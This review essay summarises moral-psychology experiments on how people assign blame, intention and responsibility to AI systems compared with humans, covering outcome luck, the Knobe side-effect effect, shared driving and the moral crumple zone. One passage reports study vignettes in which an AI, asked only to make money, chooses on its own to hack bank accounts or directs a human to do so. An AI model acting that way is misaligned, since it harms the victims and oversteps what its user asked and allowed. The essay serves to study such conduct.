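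The tsunami results from Hidalgo and colleagues show that people judge an algorithm's gamble more harshly than a politician's. This seems to contradict Stuart and Kneer, but the results do not show that bad luck counts more against the algorithm. An outcome effect is the gap between the two endings for the same decision-maker. Hidalgo and colleagues compare the politician with the algorithm after each ending, but they do not compare the gaps. In an invented example, people rate wrongness from 0 to 1 and give the politician 0.45 after a failure and 0.15 after a success, and the algorithm 0.55 and 0.25. The algorithm looks worse both times, but the outcome changes both ratings by 0.30.

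### How the model of moral judgment works

Hidalgo and colleagues' general claim comes from a statistical model. They took more than 27,000 responses to scenarios in which participants had rated harm, intention and wrongness, and fitted this equation separately for human and machine acts:

W = B₁H + B₂I + B₃HI + η + ε

W is how wrong a participant thought the act was, from 0 (extremely right) to 1 (extremely wrong). H and I are the same participant's ratings of how harmful and how intentional it was, also from 0 to 1. η is a constant for each participant, included because some people judge everything harshly, and ε is the part of W the equation doesn't explain. Fitting the equation finds the values of B₁, B₂ and B₃ that bring the predicted wrongness closest to the real ratings. B₃ shows whether harm counts for more when the act also seems intentional.

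Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, used the same equation to test whether people judge a machine more like a human when its mind seems more human. They recruited 719 people in Britain and kept 625 after checks. Participants read nine stories, eight of them from the earlier book, about a character called Alice. Alice was a human for one group and a machine for four others, described as having more or less agency (the ability to plan and act) and more or less experience (the ability to feel).

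The table gives the values from both studies, in the form without the constant for each participant.

| Whose act | Harm (B₁) | Intention (B₂) | Harm × intention (B₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, Hidalgo and colleagues | 0.182 | −0.163 | 0.513 |
| Machine, Hidalgo and colleagues | 0.345 | −0.168 | 0.303 |
| Human, Zhang and colleagues | 0.204 | 0.372 | 0.226 |
| Machine, Zhang and colleagues | 0.334 | 0.216 | 0.158 |
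| Machine with high agency, Zhang and colleagues | 0.215 | 0.222 | 0.310 |
| Machine with low agency, Zhang and colleagues | 0.380 | 0.222 | none |

If a participant rates a serious accident 0.8 for harm and 0.1 for intention, then by the book's figures harm adds 0.30 to the wrongness of the act when a machine did it and 0.19 when a human did. If the participant thinks the act was fully intentional, harm adds 0.52 for a machine and 0.56 for a human. Harm therefore counts for more in judging a machine unless the act seems clearly deliberate, with an intention rating above about 0.78.

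The book's figures suggest that people judge both humans and machines largely by harm, and that intention changes the verdict more for humans. For an act with a harm rating of 0.8, going from no intention to full intention adds about 0.07 to the wrongness of a machine's act and 0.25 to a human's. Harm alone explained over 40% of the variation in wrongness for both humans and machines, while intention alone explained 2% at most. These results don't fully support Hidalgo's statement in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* that people take an approach to machines in which "intent is irrelevant".

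The book's coefficients for intention are probably negative because some of its stories are about good deeds, such as correcting a biased hiring process, where acting on purpose makes the act better. Zhang and colleagues used only stories about mistakes and wrongdoing, and their coefficients are positive. The coefficients therefore depend heavily on the choice of stories, but both studies found that harm affects judgments of machines more when intention is low.

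Zhang and colleagues concluded that when a machine seems to have more agency, people give less weight to harm and more to intention, as they do with humans. Making the machine seem more able to feel had no reliable effect. Their evidence about harm is good, because higher agency reduced the weight of harm for a typical act whether or not their model included a constant for each participant.

The evidence about intention is less convincing, because the simplified equations in the last two rows of the table leave out terms that were not significant in both forms of the model. When all the terms are included and harm is at its median rating of 0.4, higher agency does not change the weight of intention in one form and lowers it by about 0.16 in the other.

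### Whether the two findings conflict

The model can't show how luck affects judgment. H is a rating of how harmful an act seemed, and the scenarios differ in many ways besides harm. People may rate biased hiring as both more harmful and more wrong than a misplayed national anthem, but that doesn't show how they would judge the same biased manager if, by chance, no minority candidates had applied. Participants may also rate an act as more harmful because they already think it is wrong.

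Another difficulty is that the model compares human and machine acts that received the same harm rating, but that rating depends on who acted. For example, participants judged an accident more harmful when a driverless car swerved to avoid a falling tree and hit a pedestrian than when a human driver did the same. Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge this and call their approach a "heroic assumption", one that even the people using it would consider untrue. They present the model as a rough description, which is fair.

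In the pharmacy example, the model could help predict whether staff would condemn a damaging update more if an AI agent made it than if a human technician did, but it couldn't predict how much their opinion of the agent would differ if the same update had caused no damage.

The studies also asked different questions. Hidalgo and colleagues mainly measured wrongness, whereas the inverse outcome effect is clearest for blame. A person could think using the fertiliser was very wrong and still think a robot should not be blamed for it. In Stuart and Kneer's data, the kind of agent did not significantly affect wrongness ratings on average (p = .758), but it did affect blame. The interaction between agent and outcome was also smaller for wrongness (partial eta squared of .025) than for blame.

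This difference can't explain everything, because some experiments on blame also found harsher judgments of machines. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) reviews several in which people blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver for a comparable crash, though the pattern reverses when a car and its driver fail together. Stuart and Kneer cite an experiment by Joo-Wha Hong in which people blamed AI drivers more than human drivers and the difference grew with the amount of harm, which is close to the opposite of the inverse outcome effect. Bonnefon and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings about driving apply elsewhere.

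People also do not always judge machines more harshly than humans when someone dies. Hidalgo and colleagues repeated an experiment by Malle and others, in which a repairman or a repair robot can divert a runaway train so that it kills one miner instead of four. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the repairman an average blame rating of 45 and the robot 37. This fits Hidalgo and colleagues' model, which predicts that people judge humans more harshly than machines when an act is both harmful and intentional.

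Fault may better explain why the tsunami and fertiliser cases differ. The politician who tries to evacuate everyone has a good excuse, since the gamble had the same expected result as the certain option and its aim was generous. People seem less willing to accept that excuse from an algorithm than from a human. Jarvis has no such excuse, because the employee knowingly pollutes the groundwater for a bigger potato harvest. People therefore have little to forgive in the human, which leaves less room for them to blame the robot more.

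Perceived agency explains less of this result. Stuart and Kneer described their robot as able to make its own decisions, and overall, participants credited it with about as much knowledge as the employee. The robot therefore resembles Zhang and colleagues' high-agency machine, which people judged much as they judged a human. This similarity could explain why harm did not count especially heavily against the robot. It doesn't explain why harm would reduce the blame, since a machine judged like a human should get more blame when it causes harm, as humans ordinarily do.

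Another of Hidalgo and colleagues' scenarios comes closer to the needed test. A civil engineer or an AI system is in charge of building a bridge and uses a new material that is not on the legally approved list. In one version the bridge collapses after a month in use, and in the other it is sturdier and costs less to build. The same act breaks the rules in both versions, so they differ only by luck.

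To make this a direct test of the inverse outcome effect, researchers would have to ask how much blame the engineer or the AI system deserves, and compare how much each one's blame changes between the two endings. They would also need to ask how much blame whoever put the AI system in charge deserves, to find out whether that blame rises when the AI system's falls. If the true effect on the AI system is as large as it appears in Stuart and Kneer's data (a d of about 0.4), a study would need about 100 readers per version for an 80% chance of detecting it, more than twice as many as they had.

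## Does a bad result make people think the AI decided or intended it?

People usually blame someone more for a harm they meant to cause. If an overdose convinced the pharmacy staff that the AI agent had chosen to endanger patients, they could blame the agent more without believing that luck should affect blame. Stuart and Kneer's experiment gives a weak hint of the opposite, because participants thought the robot knew less when harm occurred than when it was avoided by luck. Most research on results and intention follows a different experiment, in which the bad result is not accidental.

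### The chairman experiment

In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) asked 78 people in a Manhattan park to read a story about the chairman of a company. A vice-president tells him that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. He replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment is harmed. Some participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

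Of those who read the harm version, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read the help version said that he helped it intentionally. Knobe got a similar result from 42 people who read about a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. His order moves his soldiers either into or out of the enemy's line of fire. When the order put the soldiers in danger, 77% of readers called this intentional, compared with 30% when it took them out of danger. Across both stories, blame for harm averaged 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 6, while praise for help averaged only 1.4.

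In Knobe's cases, the vice-president tells the chairman what the programme will do, the chairman believes it, and it happens, so the result doesn't depend on chance. One chairman has learned that his programme will do damage and the other that it will do good, whereas the lucky and unlucky characters in studies of outcome luck know the same things. Going ahead with the damage is the worse decision, so people can blame that chairman more without violating the Control Principle. The puzzle is that most people say only he acted intentionally, although neither chairman cares about the side effect or acts to bring it about.

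The pharmacy equivalent would be a request to install an update that will make the software faster but will certainly make the dose labels harder to read. An operator who approves it and says that only speed matters resembles the harming chairman. Accepting a 5% risk of damage is different, so we can't tell from Knobe's result whether people would think that an operator who did so intended an overdose.

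*Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) confirmed the chairman result on a much larger scale. It tested the story on a random sample of the German population and found a wider gap than nearly all earlier studies. *The Group Knobe Effect* (Michael and Szigeti, 2018) replaced the chairman with a company board. In one version, every member personally opposes the programme and tries to stop it, but the board still adopts it in the company's interests. Most participants still thought the board harmed the environment intentionally.

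| Who caused the side effect | Study | Participants | Called the harm intentional | Called the help intentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chairman | Knobe | 78 | 82% | 23% |
| Lieutenant | Knobe | 42 | 77% | 30% |
| Chairman | Schmidt-Petri and colleagues | 2,295 | 90% | 8% |
| Board | Michael and Szigeti | 65 | 97% | 21% |
| Board whose members all objected | Michael and Szigeti | 102 | 76% | 23% |

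The figures for the boards count anyone who chose 5 or more on a 0-to-8 agreement scale, whereas the other participants answered yes or no. Even so, people seem willing to attribute intentions to something that has no single human mind, so it is reasonable to ask whether they do the same for a machine.

### Why people call a bad side effect intentional

Knobe suggested that people might call harm intentional more often than help because they give more blame for harm than praise for help. On this view, disapproving of a harm makes people readier to call it intentional. This reverses the usual order, in which people work out what someone meant and then decide how much to blame them.

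The pattern extends beyond the word "intentionally". *Moral judgment as information processing*, a 2015 review, lists experiments in which people more often said that the chairman knew about an effect, was in favour of it and "decided to" bring it about when the effect was harmful. A person who says that an AI system "decided" to harm someone may therefore be expressing disapproval as well as describing how the system works.

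The badness of the result can't be the whole explanation, though. McGuire (2014), in *Three Ambiguities in the Knobe Effect*, describes a later experiment by Knobe about a businessman in Nazi Germany who reorganises his company for profit. The change either breaks or fulfils a law designed to identify people for the concentration camps. Among participants who read that he broke the law, 81% said he did so intentionally, compared with 31% among those who read that he fulfilled it. Breaking this law was better than fulfilling it, so if badness drove the effect, the percentages should have been reversed. Knobe's explanation was that people react quickly and unconsciously when someone breaks a rule, and that this reaction remains even after they judge the rule abhorrent. McGuire objects that such a reaction is hard to test with simple questionnaires.

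The philosopher Richard Holton also explained the asymmetry in terms of rules, but in a way that makes it reasonable. As Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy (2019) describe his account, a person intentionally breaks a norm if they know they are breaking it, but intentionally follows one only if they would adjust their behaviour to fit it. The harming chairman knowingly breaks a norm against damaging the environment. The helping chairman follows a norm by coincidence, since he would have started the programme anyway. On this account, people who say that only the harming chairman acted intentionally are applying the same idea of intention to both cases.

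Another explanation is that the two chairmen have different states of mind. In *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*, Guglielmo and Malle (2010) argued that not caring about a harm suggests some willingness to see it happen, whereas not caring about a benefit suggests almost no desire for it. According to McGuire, they found that only 40–59% of participants called the harm intentional when the chairman regretted it, and 56% called the help intentional when he welcomed it. They concluded that blameworthiness does not affect judgments of intention.

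Dean Pettit and Knobe found in 2009 that people think the harming chairman wanted the side effect more than the helping chairman did. McGuire points out that, on Knobe's view, this difference in perceived desire needs explaining just as much as the difference in intention. Desire also can't explain a related finding about causation. In a story by Knobe and Fraser, a professor and an administrative assistant both take pens from a receptionist's desk, though only assistants are allowed to. The receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Most people said that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not, although neither wanted it to happen.

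Participants may also understand the two questions differently. *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries* reports four experiments in which people interpreted the harm question as being about whether the chairman acted knowing that harm would follow, and the help question as being about whether helping was his goal or his reason for acting. If so, most participants answer both questions correctly, and the percentages show little about whether morality distorts their idea of intention.

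Researchers also disagree about the role of emotion. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* uses behavioural and brain evidence to argue that emotion makes people call bad side effects intentional, while a sense of what is statistically normal makes them deny that good ones are intentional. *Cold Side-Effect Effect* reports that emotion does not explain morality's influence on judgments of intention.

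These explanations make different predictions about machines. If people only need to think that an agent knowingly broke a norm, a robot that knew about the harm should seem as guilty as the chairman. If they infer a hidden willingness from the chairman's indifference, their judgment of a robot depends largely on whether they think robots can have attitudes. A robot that "doesn't care" may seem to them like an ordinary machine rather than a callous one.

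### Whether the effect is limited to stories

The chairman story reliably produces the effect, but other stories with the same structure often don't. Lau and Reisenzein (2016), in *Evidence for the Context Dependence of the Side-Effect Effect*, gave 320 German students a story about an education minister whose programme will raise the quality of universities but leave many applicants without a place. Only 30% said that the minister intentionally kept applicants out. About the same share said that a sniper who knew that firing would reveal his position revealed it intentionally. Whether the minister and the sniper regretted, ignored or welcomed the side effect made no consistent difference, contrary to the prediction of Guglielmo and Malle's account.

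Lau and Reisenzein then tried six more stories from earlier research and found clear evidence of the effect only in the original story. However, their standard was demanding, because in these experiments they tested only bad side effects and counted the effect as present if more than half of participants called the side effect intentional. If 30% of participants called a harm intentional and 8% called a benefit intentional, the story would fail this test but still show an asymmetry.

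A more serious objection is that the effect may depend on people judging invented events. *Actor-Observer Differences in Intentional Action Intuitions* (Feltz, Harris and Perez, 2010) tested this with real money. Participants could put up to ten tokens into an account that paid slightly more than keeping them. Each token in the account also took money from another participant in the harm condition, or gave them money in the help condition. Everyone then rated their own choice and a choice that had affected them.

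Observers did not show the side-effect effect, the tendency to judge harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones. In the harm condition, participants rated their own choice as less intentional than another person's, at 2.5 versus 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. Feltz and colleagues also gave 95 other people a written version of the chairman story, in which the environmental effect began ten years later. This version produced a large side-effect effect, which appeared whether participants read about the chairman or imagined being him.

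McGuire also cites experiments with real events by Wellen and Danks (2012), in which observers judged good and bad side effects equally intentional. He concludes that the difference found in other studies may be an artefact of hypothetical cases, with almost no significance for how people actually use the idea of intention. The evidence is too weak for this conclusion. Feltz and colleagues analysed 15 people in the harm condition and 20 in the help condition, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The harm in their study was also a small loss of money in a game, which many people may not regard as a moral wrong. McGuire's objection should still lower confidence in the experiments on machines, because they also rely mostly on stories.

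### The chairman experiment with robots

Kegel and Ghanem (2024), in *You Did That on Purpose!*, compared a human with an android, which is built to look like a person, and a humanoid robot, which has a roughly human shape but usually still looks like a machine. They found the side-effect effect for the human and the android, but not for the humanoid robot. They suggest that the effect becomes more relevant as robots become more human-like.

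The android result remains unexplained, as none of the existing explanations that Kegel and Ghanem tested in a mediation analysis accounted for it. An effect can be statistically significant for the android but not for the humanoid even if the true difference between them is small, so the strength of any claim that the robots differ depends on a direct comparison of the two effects. Appearance is also a poor guide to most AI systems. The pharmacy's agent has no body, so people would have to judge how human-like it is from its language and behaviour.

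In *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, O'Reilly, Marchesi and Wykowska (2025) ran seven vignette experiments on whether good or bad consequences change how people judge a robot and a human. The results depended on whether the stories described the character in mental terms, such as what it wanted or cared about.

| Story | Character | Intention | Moral responsibility or praise |
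|---|---|---|---|
| With mental descriptions | Human | Higher after bad consequences | Responsibility higher after bad consequences |
| With mental descriptions | Robot | No difference | Responsibility higher after bad consequences |
| Without mental descriptions | Human and robot | Higher after good consequences | Praise higher after good consequences |

In the stories with mental descriptions, participants showed the familiar pattern when judging the human. They held the person more responsible, and thought the person had acted more intentionally, when the action had bad consequences. They also held the robot more responsible when its action had bad consequences, but they did not think it had acted more intentionally. The robot's result for intention resembles Kegel and Ghanem's result for the humanoid robot.

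When O'Reilly and colleagues removed the mental descriptions and clarified the question about moral responsibility, the pattern reversed for both characters, and participants judged good consequences to be more intentional than bad ones. The researchers suggest that without explicit signs of a guilty mind, people charitably assume that the harm was not deliberate.

The reversal fits Guglielmo and Malle's view that the chairman's callous remark accounts for much of the effect in Knobe's experiment. It counts against the idea that a bad result alone makes people see intention. It also suggests that how people describe an AI system's behaviour could matter more than the result. If the pharmacy writes in its incident report that the agent "ignored" the danger to patients, readers may see the overdose as more deliberate than if the report only lists the agent's actions and the risk it stated.

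Both sets of experiments compare good consequences with bad ones, so neither tests outcome luck. The pharmacy example instead compares an accident with the same act when nothing goes wrong. The chairman design has no direct equivalent of a near miss, because a harmless update does not produce a benefit that anyone could call intentional.

### Does harm make people look for an agent?

Bad results seem to make people more likely to think that somebody or something acted. They have to think this before they can ask whether an AI meant to cause an overdose. In *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (Morewedge, 2009), participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Participants had to judge whether their partner was a human or a computer. They more often believed it was a human when the offer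 was unusually bad than when it was unusually good, even when human partners had no money at stake and so nothing to gain from being unfair.

In two further experiments, participants watched gambles that another, impartial participant might have influenced. They were most likely to suspect this person's influence when the gamble lost, although Morewedge had told them that wins and losses were equally likely.

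In the ultimatum game, the computer was the option without an agent, so an unfair offer made participants think of a person. If people treat AI systems the same way, an overdose should make them look for a human behind it, such as the operator or the vendor. That would fit Stuart and Kneer's suggestion that people blame a robot less after harm because they are searching for a responsible person. But people sometimes treat the machine as the agent. In Carnegie Mellon University's *When Bad Things Happen*, Morewedge remarked that people who lose an important file seem prone to believe that "their computer is out to get them".

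The tendency appears in infancy. Hamlin and Baron (2014), in *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, found that six-month-olds treated a mechanical claw as an agent when it caused a bad outcome but not when it caused a good one. Infants that young have little experience of blaming people, which suggests that the link between harm and agency doesn't come from years of practice. The infants attributed agency to the machine itself, whereas the computer in the ultimatum game was not seen as an agent.

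*The Harm-Made Mind* (Ward, Olsen and Wegner, 2013) found that people attributed more mind to an unconscious entity after reading that someone had harmed it on purpose. According to LiveScience, the cases included a robot stabbed by its caretaker and a permanently unconscious patient starved by a corrupt nurse. Ward and colleagues think that people assume harm must have a victim who can suffer. But people attributed less mind to clearly conscious victims after the harm. These findings are about the victims of harm, so they don't directly apply to AI systems that cause it.

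In all of these cases, the robot or patient was the victim. Kuster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, showed 253 people pictures of human and robot characters and similarly found that people attributed more mind to characters with visible injuries, regardless of whether the other party's intentions were kind or malicious. At most, these studies suggest that people may see more mind in an AI system that someone mistreats. They give no reason to think that an AI system that injures a patient will seem to have more of a mind.

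The closest evidence about machines that do harm comes from research on robots' faces. *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* (2025) reports that emotional information about a robot can make it seem more intentional, both in people's ratings and in their automatic brain responses. If that holds for stories about damage, an AI system with a bad reputation could seem to act more deliberately than one without such a reputation. But people learn about a reputation before they judge an event, so this would not show that one unlucky result has the same effect.

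### "It was only programmed"

When people explain their judgments of AI systems in their own words, they often deny that the system intended anything. Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022), in *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, collected real incidents in which people had seen an AI system do something morally wrong, and wrote nearly identical versions about a human. Participants rated the humans' behaviour as more wrong, more intentional and more blameworthy than the AI systems'.

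The written explanations showed why. Participants more often described an AI system as programmed, and therefore as not having intended the result. They saw humans as fully in control of their actions, and either held them fully responsible or excused the behaviour as a mistake. Calling an action a mistake excuses someone who could have done better, while calling it programmed suggests that somebody else made the choice.

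Wilson and colleagues repeated the study and showed some participants the matching story about the other kind of agent, which made no significant difference to their judgments. People therefore probably judge humans and AI systems differently because of what they believe about machines, not because of inattention, if we apply the side-by-side test that Kneer and Skoczeń used for luck.

### Seeing a mind and assigning blame

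If people excuse an AI system because it was programmed, they should blame it more when they think it has a more human mind. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested this with stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. In the first study, 180 participants divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government, and rated how much of a mind the AI had from 1 to 7. Each extra point on the mind scale was associated with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3.0 fewer for the company.

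Joo separately measured how much participants thought the AI had agency (whether it was aware of its surroundings, could plan and could "make intentional decisions") and experience (whether it could feel emotions and had a personality). Each point of agency went with only about 1 percentage point more responsibility for the AI, compared with about 4 for each point of experience. The lowest and highest agency ratings would therefore differ by about 6 points out of 100. Participants who thought an AI system could make decisions were only slightly more inclined to hold it responsible, unless they also saw it as something like a person.

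In two further studies, Joo described one AI system as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who had a dog and liked Star Wars, and another as Tony, who could make intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar. Participants blamed both more than the same systems without these details, which supports a causal link. The effects were small. For Tony, the increase was d = 0.35, with p = .04 on a one-sided test, or about .08 on the usual two-sided test. The descriptions also raised perceived agency and experience together, so it is unclear which of the two mattered.

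Joo found that the company received less responsibility when the AI seemed more human, but only in the studies where the shares had to add up to 100%, so that any increase for the AI had to come from someone else. In the study about Tay, where participants rated each party freely, blame for the others did not fall. In all three studies, the AI received less blame than the human parties. Joo collected the data in early 2022, before most people had talked to a fluent chatbot, so people may now rate AI minds higher than these participants did.

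People can also blame an agent without thinking that it intended the harm. In the German survey, 110 people said that the chairman had not harmed the environment intentionally. They still rated his blame at 3.7 on average, on a scale from 1 (no blame) to 6, while those who thought the harm was intentional rated it at 5.3. Blaming him without thinking he intended the harm is reasonable, since he knew about it and could have prevented it.

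O'Reilly and colleagues' experiments seem to show the same separation more sharply, because participants judged the robot more responsible after bad consequences but did not attribute more intention to it. However, "responsible" can also mean that the robot caused the result, and the pattern changed once the researchers clarified the question and removed the mental descriptions of the robot. It is therefore unclear how much of the increase in responsibility was blame.

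The experiments give little support to the idea that harm, by itself, makes people think an AI system intended it. Judgments of intention and blame are most closely linked when people compare different kinds of agent. People attribute more intention and more blame to humans than to AI systems, and they blame a more human-like AI system more than a plainer one. The link is weaker when people judge what one machine has done, because they can hold it responsible for harm while saying that it was only carrying out its programming. If the pharmacy staff blame the agent more after the overdose, they may well do so without believing that it intended anything.

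## When a person and an AI act together, how does the result divide credit and blame?

Staff who hear about the pharmacy overdose can judge both the agent and the operator, and the outcome could change how they divide the blame. In most experiments where participants judge both parties, the outcome is always harmful, so the results show how people split blame but not whether a luckier outcome would have changed the split. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked participants about both parties and also varied the outcome.

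### A driver with an AI assistant

In their story, a driver reaches a junction in bad visibility while another car, which has priority, approaches from the right. The driver's car has an AI assistant that is inactive in some versions and in others advises the driver by speaking or by vibrating the steering wheel. The driver either crashes or avoids a crash. Each of 746 participants read one version and rated how responsible the driver and the assistant were, on a slider from −100 to 100. They also rated blame or praise, causal influence, and whether each party could have done otherwise.

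Speech and vibration produced the same ratings, so Longin and colleagues combined them. The table shows the differences in average responsibility ratings between versions, in points on the 200-point scale.

| Comparison | Driver | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Active assistant instead of inactive, after a crash | 28 lower | 47 higher |
| Active assistant instead of inactive, crash averted | 43 lower | 137 higher |
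| Crash averted instead of crash, inactive assistant | 18 higher | About the same (4 points) |
| Crash averted instead of crash, active assistant | About the same (3 points) | 86 higher |

The last row contains the main result. When the assistant was active, participants held it much more responsible for a safe ending than for a crash (d = 1.64), but the ending made almost no difference to how responsible they held the driver (d = 0.05). After a crash, the driver's rating was 68 points above the assistant's. When the driver avoided the crash, the assistant's rating was 14 points above the driver's. Longin and colleagues treat the 14-point gap as a tie because their regression model found no significant difference, although their confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 to 24 points.

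The gap between the driver's and the assistant's responsibility ratings was wider after a bad outcome because the assistant's rating fell, not because the driver's rose. An active assistant lowered the driver's rating by 43 points when the outcome was good and by 28 points when it was bad, so it reduced the driver's credit more than the driver's blame.

Oddly, participants held the assistant responsible even though they described it as a tool in every version. To test whether people would hold any warning system responsible, Longin and colleagues gave 194 other people the crash story with a system that had no AI. Activating this system did not significantly change either party's rating, and the researchers concluded that people share responsibility with a warning system only when AI powers it.

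This control supports the conclusion about the machine better than the conclusion about the driver. The AI assistant's rating rose by 47 points when it was active, while the ordinary system's fell by 14. But the driver's rating fell by 17 points (interval 6 to 29) when the ordinary system was active, compared with 28 for the AI. An ordinary warning system may therefore excuse a driver to some extent. Longin and colleagues ran the control only with a crash, so it can't show whether people would give an ordinary warning system the same credit as an AI for a safe ending.

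### Whether luck explains the gap

Longin and colleagues call the 86-point gap an outcome bias and say it fits Stuart and Kneer's inverse outcome effect. There are two reasons to doubt that the gap is a response to luck.

Longin and colleagues ran the experiment in two stages. All 388 people in the first read about a crash, and all 358 in the second read about a crash averted. The researchers randomly assigned the other details within each stage, but not the ending, so differences between the two groups could contribute to the gap between the results for the two endings. They are unlikely to account for much of it, though, because the groups were similar in age and education and rated the inactive assistant within 4 points of each other. A group that was more generous to AI systems would probably have rated that assistant higher too.

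The other, more serious doubt is that a warning that works contributes more to the result than one that fails. If the wheel vibrates and the driver brakes in time, the vibration helped prevent a crash, but if the driver crashes anyway, the vibration did not cause the crash. Participants who called the assistant more responsible for the safe ending may have been judging its causal role correctly, since "responsible" can refer only to causation. This reading fits the ratings of the inactive assistant, which hardly changed between the two endings, because it could not contribute to either.

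The same ambiguity could arise in the pharmacy when the agent flags a dangerous dose. If the operator corrects the dose, the agent deserves some credit for helping to prevent an overdose. If the operator overlooks the flag, the agent doesn't deserve blame for the overdose. A big difference in its responsibility rating would therefore be neither surprising nor a bias, even though its conduct was the same both times.

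Asking participants whether the assistant deserved blame for an accident or praise for avoiding one doesn't remove the difficulty, because a system that has done nothing wrong can deserve praise without ever deserving blame. Longin and colleagues' assistant had earned little or no blame. Stuart and Kneer's knowing robot was at fault whatever the weather did, yet people withheld blame from it after harm. Longin and colleagues' result therefore doesn't confirm Stuart and Kneer's, although the two look alike.

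Longin and colleagues offer two other explanations. Earlier research found that people see human advisers as more in control, and so more responsible, when their advice turns out well, and the same may be true of AI advice. People may also need to see an intention before they blame someone, but not before they praise them. Either explanation would make the gap a real feature of how people judge AI assistants, but the experiment can't separate them from the simpler point about causation.

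A better test would have the assistant make a mistake and let chance decide whether it causes harm. For example, the assistant could tell the driver that the road is clear when it isn't. The driver pulls out, and another car either hits them or brakes in time. The assistant's mistake and the driver's trust in it would be the same in both versions. If researchers randomly assigned participants to one version and asked how much they blamed the driver and the assistant, they would learn whether bad luck shifts blame between the two.

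Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025) also varied whether a decision shared by a human and an AI turned out well or badly, but in everyday collaborations. Overall, their 321 participants were more likely to hold the AI system responsible than the person. The tendency to blame the driver much more than the AI after a crash therefore does not extend to everyone who works with AI.

### Dividing blame when the result is always bad

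Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) studied cars with two drivers, in which one drives and the other watches and can take over. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In Tesla's Autopilot the car drives and the person watches, while in Toyota's Guardian system the person drives and the car watches. In every story in the main studies, the car kills a pedestrian. In some stories the first driver is on a safe course and the second swerves into the pedestrian, so only the second makes a mistake. In others the first driver heads for the pedestrian and the second fails to step in, so both make a mistake.

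When only one driver made a mistake, that driver got most of the blame. In the first study, with 786 participants, each driver received a rating out of 100 that combined blame and causal responsibility. Making the mistake raised a driver's rating by 64 points, while being human instead of a machine raised it by only 2. When both drivers made mistakes, the human's rating was 17 points higher than the machine's.

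The machine got less blame because it had a human partner. As the main driver, it scored 57 for blame when a human was watching and 68 when a second machine was watching, although it drove the same way in both cases. Awad and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suggest that people may see a person's free choice as a better explanation of an event than a physical cause, and may not know whether a machine's action is more like a choice or a physical cause.

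The size of this effect varied widely. The gap in blame between human and machine was 17 points again in the second study, 11 when 375 people read the story as a realistic newspaper article, and only 3 when a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans read similar articles. The last sample best represents the public, and its result supports a much weaker claim than the paper's title, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, might suggest.

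Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that participants blamed whichever party broke a norm, and blamed humans and machines equally for doing so. Their three studies, with 628 participants, used stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted autonomously and either broke a norm or kept to it. Their results may differ from those of Awad and colleagues because one driver in a shared car supervises the other, whereas the human and machine in these stories acted independently.

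In their third study, Meier and colleagues found that blaming one party reduced the blame for the other. If that is right, anything that makes people blame an AI system less, including a bad result, could make them blame the operator more. But neither Joo's study with free ratings nor *Hazardous machinery* found this trade-off.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied who made the harmful choice. In their basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Other versions gave the AI less or more freedom, or swapped the roles so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

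| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to hack banks, and AI does | 87 | 47 |
| Human tells AI to make money, and AI chooses to hack banks | 50 | 74 |
| AI decides by itself to seek money and hack banks | 49 | 73 |
| AI tells human to hack banks, and human does | 87 | 57 |
| AI tells human to make money, and human chooses to hack banks | 94 | 25 |

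People mostly blamed whoever chose the crime. But in the same role, the human got more blame than the AI. A human who decided to hack banks got a blame score of 94, compared with 74 for an AI that did. A human who carried out an AI's order to hack got 87, compared with 47 for an AI that carried out a human's order. Carro and Lagnado explain this by autonomy, since people may think that a human can refuse an order and an AI system can't.

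The user who had asked only for money still received about half the maximum blame, but the amount depended on who else was in the story. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer that skipped its security tests, ratings of the user fell while ratings of the AI stayed much the same. In another version, they described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a software tool that carried it out. Blame for the user dropped from 50 to 28, although the user's conduct had not changed.

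The banks' customers lose their money in every version, and the pedestrian always dies in the stories about cars. These experiments show that blame depends on who made the mistake, who made the decision and who else was involved. To learn how luck affects blame, researchers would need a version in which the AI tries the same theft but the bank happens to block the transfers.

### The moral crumple zone

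Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that accidents involving automated systems tend to leave the nearest human with blame that belongs elsewhere. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person with little control over an automated system who absorbs the moral and legal responsibility when it fails, which protects the technology at that person's expense.

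One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so the operators wrongly thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. Elish points out that managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filter whose blockage started the accident, and that the operators made wrong decisions because they had wrong information.

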